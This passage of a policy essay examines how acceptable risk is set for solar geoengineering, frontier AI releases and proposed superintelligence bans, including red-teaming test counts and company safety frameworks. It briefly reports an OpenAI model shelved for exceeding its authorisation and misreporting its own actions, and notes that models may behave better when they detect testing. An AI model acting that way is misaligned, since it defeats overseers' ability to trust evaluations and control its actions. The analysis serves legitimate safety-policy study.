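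Only one ARIA-funded experiment had started by mid-2026. In January, a team in northern Canada began pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. A British team hopes to charge a patch of fog the size of a football field in winter 2027, and another will not spray seawater before 2028. Only one of the five experiments concerns stratospheric particles. It would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container, expose the dust to the air there without releasing any, and bring it all back.

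ARIA's conditions set a threshold for acceptable risk that researchers can meet, because the conditions exclude any experiment large enough to affect the climate. The programme can therefore improve the models but cannot test the climate's response.

### Companies and rules in late 2026

Private companies have been less patient. Make Sunsets, a small American firm, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. According to the German broadcaster DW, it has launched 213 by its own count. Mexico responded to its early flights with a ban. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the firm had 13 months of cash left.

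Stardust is a more serious venture. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its particles are made of silica and calcium carbonate. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* notes that a 2023 investor presentation mentioned outdoor tests that Stardust had not made public. Stardust described the tests as checks of measuring equipment.

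No international law forbids research or deployment. Lazard records that countries have twice proposed resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. More than 30 American states have considered bans, some inspired by the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails are secret chemicals. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap's report on the meeting, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), described a field still divided over money, governance and deployment.

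### Has anyone named an acceptable risk?

No government or major scientific body appears to have stated a level of risk at which it would approve reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, but would allow small experiments under the right conditions. In May 2026, a working paper from the UN Environment Programme found that the technology was not currently a viable response to climate change, but called continued research under global oversight prudent. Neither gave a risk figure that would change its recommendation.

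Stardust has come closest to setting an acceptable level of risk in advance, although it would profit from approval. Waxman and colleagues would limit the average loss of ozone over most of the globe to 1 Dobson unit, about 0.3% of the ozone layer and less than a third of its natural variation from year to year. They would limit warming of the lower stratosphere in the tropics to 1.5°C, roughly what major volcanic eruptions have caused. They would also require the particles' effect to fall by nearly two-thirds within a year after releases stop and become negligible in about five years. In comments published in Irvine's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (2026), Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, invited outsiders to judge the company against these requirements.

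It is good practice to publish limits before the evidence comes in, but these limits have large gaps. Waxman and colleagues do not say how confident anyone must be that a system meets them. Their ozone limit is slightly below what instruments can now detect as a trend, so a regulator would have to rely partly on models to enforce it. They set no limit on harm from changes in rainfall or extreme weather, and instead require operators to be able to adjust the cooling from month to month. They say someone must first decide which harms matter most, and that this will take a wide effort by the scientific community.

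To fill these gaps, a government would have to specify how many lives the cooling must save on balance and how much worse off it may leave the hardest-hit region. It would also have to decide how far to trust climate models on rainfall, since measurements could take decades.

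## Risk limits for the most capable AI models

No government has said how low the risk of cooling the planet would have to be for it to approve doing so. The companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own risk limits since 2023. Before releasing a model, a developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that block harmful answers, and must then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Most of the published limits describe what a model can do, and hardly any state how much harm the developer would accept.

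### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example: the chance that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

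Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because capabilities matter only for the harm they might do. That harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get hold of it and how well others can defend themselves. A company that looks only at capabilities may guard against a danger that other obstacles already prevent. It may also accept far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, since the two capability thresholds aren't measured in the same unit. A risk threshold lets the developer choose the cheapest safeguards that work, and makes it harder to decide afterwards that a bad result was acceptable.

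Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why models fail. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates for models they want to release. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single person controls the overall estimate.

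Choosing the number is hard too. Other industries offer little guidance, since their regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A model has so many uses that someone must also decide which harms count. The narrower the category of harm, the stricter its limit should be. For example, American regulators once limited each of three dangers from rocket launches to 30 in a million, and later merged these limits into a single one of 100 in a million.

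Capability thresholds avoid many of these difficulties, because it is much easier to test what a model can do than to predict what people will do with it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using them together with risk thresholds. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then trace how a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold without added safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on those capabilities. Until risk estimates improve, the risk threshold would inform decisions but not settle them. For instance, exceeding it might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests.

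An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a company will accept a rise of at most 0.01 percentage points a year in the chance that someone makes a biological weapon with its model's help. Its analysts guess that 200 people a year will seriously seek that help, that each will make 100 attempts to get past the safeguards, and that one in 1,000 of those who succeed will go on to make a weapon. If the safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts, about two people a year will get through, and the yearly chance of a weapon will rise by

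(200 × 100 / 10,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 0.2%.

This is 20 times the limit, so the safeguards may fail at most once in 200,000 attempts. A much weaker model might need no safeguards. If all 200 people got its help but each then had only a one in 2 million chance of being able to make a weapon, the risk would be exactly at the limit, so the capability threshold should be set at that level.

The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has good data on how many people would try or how often they would succeed. If the company has underestimated either number tenfold, its safeguards need to be ten times better.

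### If-then commitments

Companies have mostly used capability thresholds in what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, called "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.)

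People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree to promise safeguards in case a model becomes able to help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. Those who doubt this will ever happen give up little by agreeing, and those who expect it next year get a commitment to act without having to prove the danger first.

However, the commitment has to be clear enough for testers to tell when a model has reached the threshold, and the developer must say how well the safeguards have to work. The commitment has force because the developer promises to delay, which is also the expensive part.

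### What the companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or safeguards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. That month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

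Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none specified both a severity of harm and its probability. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a failure rate below 1%.

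The percentages deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that developed the underlying approach and helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. They scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of safety practices and gave Meta 5% rather than 21%. But the weighting of the criteria does not affect the finding that nobody had stated an acceptable probability of harm.

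Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks without giving that number. The table's entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their frameworks as Stelling and colleagues found them in 2025.

| Company | What calls for extra safeguards | What the safeguards should achieve | Stated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities, such as significant help for people with basic scientific training in making chemical or biological weapons | A "strong argument" that such people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | None |
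| OpenAI | Capabilities rated "High" or "Critical" | Resistance to misuse, monitoring, and restricted access | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" that bring a heightened risk of severe harm | Security and other safeguards matched to the level | None |
| Meta | A model that could "substantially contribute" to a route to catastrophe | Risk no higher than that of a model that could not | None |

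The plainest gap is in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, where Meta promises to continue developing a model in its most dangerous category "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", but doesn't say what those levels are. The condition for release is a little clearer because it compares the model with a safer one, but it uses the word "substantially" without giving a figure. In the first version of the framework, published in 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model in this category, but the second version lets development continue with safeguards.

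Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that it cannot specify in detail which tests will show that a model is too dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It asks developers for a strong argument instead, but acknowledges that they may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. This approach suits dangers that nobody can measure, but it leaves the standard of proof to whoever judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy do this.

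A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models define measurable tiers for each serious risk in advance, justify them, and allow a margin for error. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and can define its tiers by capabilities alone. A regulator can therefore check whether a developer has kept to its own limit, but has no official figure to compare that limit with.

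A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Under either regime, a company has a reason to write vaguely, because it is hard to show that it has broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

### How much a clean test can prove

Developers look for failures in their safeguards by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful. If a model passes every test, how much safer should that make people think it is? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the answer by comparing two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and gives a harmful response in a proportion p of tests, or it is acceptable and does so half as often. After n tests without a harmful response, the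 odds that the model is unsafe equal the original odds multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The approval rule permits release when these odds are at most 1/L, where L is the loss ratio. Suppose L is 100 and the two possibilities start out equally likely. The odds then have to fall to 1/100. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 tests, each clean test multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so release requires 915 clean tests. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000 tests, release requires 92,097.

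These figures are about double what the ordinary zero-failure calculation gives. A model that fails once in 100 tests has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 tests in a row, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Kaur's figure is higher because her "acceptable" model also fails, once in 200 tests. It too is unlikely to pass a long series, so a clean run is weaker evidence that a model is the acceptable one. If the acceptable model never failed, Kaur's formula would also give 459.

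| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Clean tests if the acceptable model fails half as often | Clean tests if the acceptable model never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 | 460,515 |

The right calculation depends on the claim. A developer that says it has halved a model's failure rate needs the larger number of tests, 915 on Kaur's assumptions, because it has to distinguish the new rate from the old one. If it only wants to show that the rate is below a threshold of 1 in 100, about 460 tests are enough, from the formula ln(1 + L)/t for a threshold t. The number also depends on the starting odds. On the same assumptions, someone who already considered the model 90% likely to be acceptable would need 478 clean tests instead of 915, and someone who considered it 90% likely to be unsafe would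 need 1,351.

Kaur assumes, for illustration, that a developer could run at most 100,000 tests. The eight public test suites in the paper have at most 2,100 prompts each, and AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520. Passing all 520 shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. That is useful evidence about common failures, but a model that fails once in 1,000 tests would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. In the invented biological weapons example, the safeguards must fail no more than once in 200,000 attempts, and showing that they meet this limit would take more than 900,000 tests without a failure, by the more lenient calculation.

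The requirement is usually higher, because test prompts resemble one another. If prompts come in groups of 25 variants, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between responses within each group, the number of tests needed rises by a factor of 3.4, from 915 to about 3,100. Companies seldom report enough detail for readers to make this correction. Anthropic's report on an early model, Claude 2, recorded responses worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled each prompt five times, and a reader cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal.

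Skilled attackers can learn much more from far fewer attempts. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one only 10% of the time. Each failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were, so three failed campaigns satisfy a loss ratio of 100. If the team could break the acceptable model 85% of the time, it would take 12 failed campaigns. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't make a test good, and developers need to try their methods on a model they know to be dangerous, which Kaur says they rarely report doing. The campaigns also have to be independent. A hundred prompts from one expert who adapts each to the last count as a single trial, and two teams that know the same tricks count as little more than one.

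All these numbers are valid only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and one that behaves better during tests could pass any number of them. Even without that problem, passing tests is not enough evidence about very rare harms, as with reactor software, so a developer also needs other evidence, such as monitoring of how people use the model.

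### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other concerned how it reported its own actions.

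This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It is weaker evidence for limits set in advance, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores the model needed. Requiring a new model to be at least as safe as the previous one is a sensible minimum that engineers can meet. But meeting it does not show that the previous model was safe enough, and a developer could release a long series of equally risky models without ever failing.

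Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision and for recently pausing work on other models over similar concerns. But he objected to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, for much the same reason HSE wanted Parliament to have the final say on nuclear risks. Nobody outside OpenAI could have required it to make the cautious choice it made this time.

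In November OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It also announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. How much the safety cases restrain OpenAI will depend on how low they must show the risk to be and on who can reject them.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

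Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained the industry's best-known if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The wording was less emphatic than its reputation, since the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* says that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

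Anthropic adjusted the details several times. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of a threshold, because the fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. This may be right, but Anthropic made the change eight days before first applying the standard to a model. Announcing a limit in advance is meant to prevent such late changes, or at least the suspicion of them.

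On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. In the new policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if one stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

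The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such commitments worthless at any company. In a second article, he objected that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding.

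Anthropic's argument is about the baseline risk. If a rival would release an equally capable model with worse safeguards, a pause prevents less harm than it seems to, and the loss ratio falls. The reasoning is valid, but every developer can use it. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies include how they expect competitors to behave in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

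The timing also weakens the claim that Anthropic was only preparing for the future, because it removed the promise to pause when the promise was becoming more likely to matter. Two weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes, the company had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It handled the doubt cautiously by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

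Anthropic still makes two conditional commitments. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but a company needs no policy for that. The two commitments do not cover a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when outsiders would most want somebody to stop.

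The policy now also requires Anthropic to publish reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, explaining whether the benefits justify those risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. These requirements make it easier to see what level of risk Anthropic is accepting, but only after the company has accepted it.

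### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closer to a number than anything else in its policy. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If models would normally improve in a year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase, or two years' progress in one. The concern is that AI that speeds up its own development could bring every other danger before anyone can prepare for it.

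Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that progress itself had to double, because doubling researchers' productivity might increase progress by much less. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed steady, reasoning that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. Both clarifications are reasonable, and Anthropic published them. But the July one made the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect one week before the date that the company's next risk report applied to.

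That report, published in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

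In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. According to AP (2026), METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research in October found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

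When the estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on the standard of proof, which Anthropic had not set. If missing a crossing would be four times as bad as a false alarm, the approval rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the chance that it had been was below one in five. For an early warning, that seems better than waiting for the central estimate to pass 2.

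*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its planned initial public offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic deserves some credit for using the forward-looking part of its definition instead of waiting for clearer proof.

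The declaration requires less of Anthropic than the word "threshold" suggests. Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable", and Anthropic must send any heavily redacted risk report on such a model to an outside reviewer. This duty may not apply yet, because Anthropic has not said that any existing model crosses the threshold. The promise to delay until catastrophic risk is contained would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it is unlikely to find that evidence.

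Outsiders cannot easily check the decision either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good safety reason for secrecy, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in not helping its competitors.

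## Proposals to ban superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release. Some politicians and scientists want to take that decision away from companies for the most powerful systems by banning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking. A ban would also delay or prevent whatever good the technology might do, such as curing diseases that are killing people now. The length of the delay depends on what would end the ban, and the proposals differ greatly on that.

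### What would lift the prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Frank Wilczek, one of the four physicists who had reviewed the Brookhaven collider.

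Public support is the easier condition to check. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence, but the 95% must include people who want modest regulation and people with no opinion. The objection of the 64% also depends on scientists' views, so many of them might drop it if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable.

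That leaves the scientific consensus, but the statement names no level of risk for scientists to agree on. The signatories seem to have different levels in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which suggests a developer could satisfy it. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to the nil risk that HSE considered impossible. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be beyond our understanding and control, in which case no evidence could justify lifting the ban.

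A regulator could define "shown to be safe" in a way that evidence can satisfy. For example, it could choose a panel of researchers in advance, ask each for the probability that a particular project would end in catastrophe, and allow the project once 90% of them put it below 1 in 1,000. Researchers' opinions would probably have to change a great deal before any project passed. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5%, fifty times that limit.

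The words "will be done" make the condition even harder to meet, because scientists would have to agree on how developers will behave as well as what they could do. A proven safety method would not be enough if a careless company might ignore it. Because the prohibition covers development, the evidence would also have to come from theory and weaker systems. AI researchers are better placed than climate scientists, because they can test their methods on increasingly capable models. But nobody could test those methods on a system more capable than the people overseeing it without building one.

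### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September 2026. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to meet the first condition. A court could plausibly find that some models already on sale meet that condition. The October statement has a higher bar. Its context paragraph, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

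The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, counts six such traits, any one of which is enough. Another of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless or deliberate violations.

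The bill apparently provides no way for superintelligence to be permitted. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the ban permanent, and the sponsors' summary mentions no way to apply for an exemption. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and obtain the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. The summary gives no deadline for the rules and no level of risk that they should allow.

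Other bills would end a ban only after further government action. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate, would halt data center construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that would keep the moratorium in place until such a law expressly ends it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

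| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar, permanent ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Only a new law, apparently |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Development of other advanced AI | A working department with rules and a review process |
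| Sanders's moratorium | New and upgraded AI data centres | A safety law that expressly ends it |
| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving AI | Federal safeguards |

Strictly speaking, a permanent ban does not create an unmeetable burden of proof, because it sets no burden of proof at all. Its sponsors have judged that no foreseeable evidence would justify building superintelligence, and a later Congress could disagree. The ban on precursor traits is harder to defend because, read literally, it would stop a safety researcher from keeping a dangerous model to study it. Such studies are among the few ways to find out whether a stronger system could be made safe.

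The bill has little chance in the current Congress, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worries, wanted a "more measured approach". Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes a British bill with the same aim.

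### The case for a very high standard

Supporters of a ban point out that people can still build superintelligence next year if they refuse to build it this year, whereas nobody could undo human extinction. The people exposed to the danger have not agreed to it, and most have no say in what a handful of companies do. A signatory of the October statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

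Developers also judge their own work. William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control advanced AI, gives an example in *Principles for the AGI Race*. An early draft of the company's safety framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated a "Critical" danger. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, if he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then promised not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk, but its chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Saunders thinks that people who have spent years building something cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers.

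Saunders proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, though 10 times might be, if the people doing the calculation were confident that they had not made a tenfold error. They would have to examine costs and benefits with equal rigour and submit the case to independent reviewers. He also ranks the kinds of evidence. The best would be a mathematical proof that the risk is impossible, but he thinks this is unobtainable for AI. The weaker kinds are a precise physical theory, a safety case that scientists broadly accept, and failed attempts to find dangerous abilities through testing. He considers it unacceptable to rely on patching each dangerous behaviour as it appears, because a developer who does not understand the cause cannot know how many similar problems remain.

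Saunders would prefer a safety case showing that the risk is below an acceptable level, no matter how useful the system is. He fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to write one, so he accepts weighing benefits against risks instead. This makes his standard possible to meet, but it also means a large enough promised benefit could justify a large risk.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) keeps the stricter standard. It assumes that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which matches people at all kinds of thinking, but takes no position on whether the takeover would be wise. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to an expert board before and after the main training run, before any internal use, and each time they gave the model new access to data or systems.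 The board would set the acceptable level of risk, and the work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can produce watertight safety cases for them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Admitting this is more honest than demanding proof and letting readers assume it exists. Developers might be unable to meet the burden of proof for years, but research could change that, and the proposal makes such research a priority. The checkpoint before training is the hardest to pass, because the team has no model to test and new abilities can appear without warning.

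### What it costs to wait

While a ban is in force, people keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers, tried to calculate this loss of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

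His simplest calculation counts only the remaining years of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could bring everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it increases expected lifespan when

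(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Discounting, or giving less weight to years further in the future, also lowers it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of expected life is worth about 18 years now and 1,400 years about 33, so the acceptable risk is 44%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, it would rise to 72%.

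These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom is mainly interested in when to build it, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. If people with an average of 40 years left die at a steady rate, about 2.5% of them die each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good outcome by about 2.5% of its current value. At a risk of 20%, the chance of a good outcome is 80%, so the risk has to fall by about 2 percentage points that year. The table shows how long it is best to wait in this simple version of the model, without discounting.

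| Chance of catastrophe if built now | Best wait if the risk falls by a tenth each year | Best wait if the risk halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 4.6 years |

With the slower progress, the wait ends when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, a level that would horrify most people. Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

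However, the steady death rate of 2.5% a year makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Only about 0.76% of people die each year (62 million of 8.2 billion), because most are far from the end of their lives. With the real death rate, the 8-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones reached more cautious conclusions in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), because he asked what people would risk in order to become richer. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

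g > δ × v.

For Americans, v is about 6, since they value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, they should carry on until v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them.

When people should stop depends on how fast v rises with income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, v does not reach 10 until people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start in either case.

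Jones then extended his model so that AI could lengthen lives as well. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The figures follow from his model if people die at a rate of 1% a year and discount the future by a further 1%.

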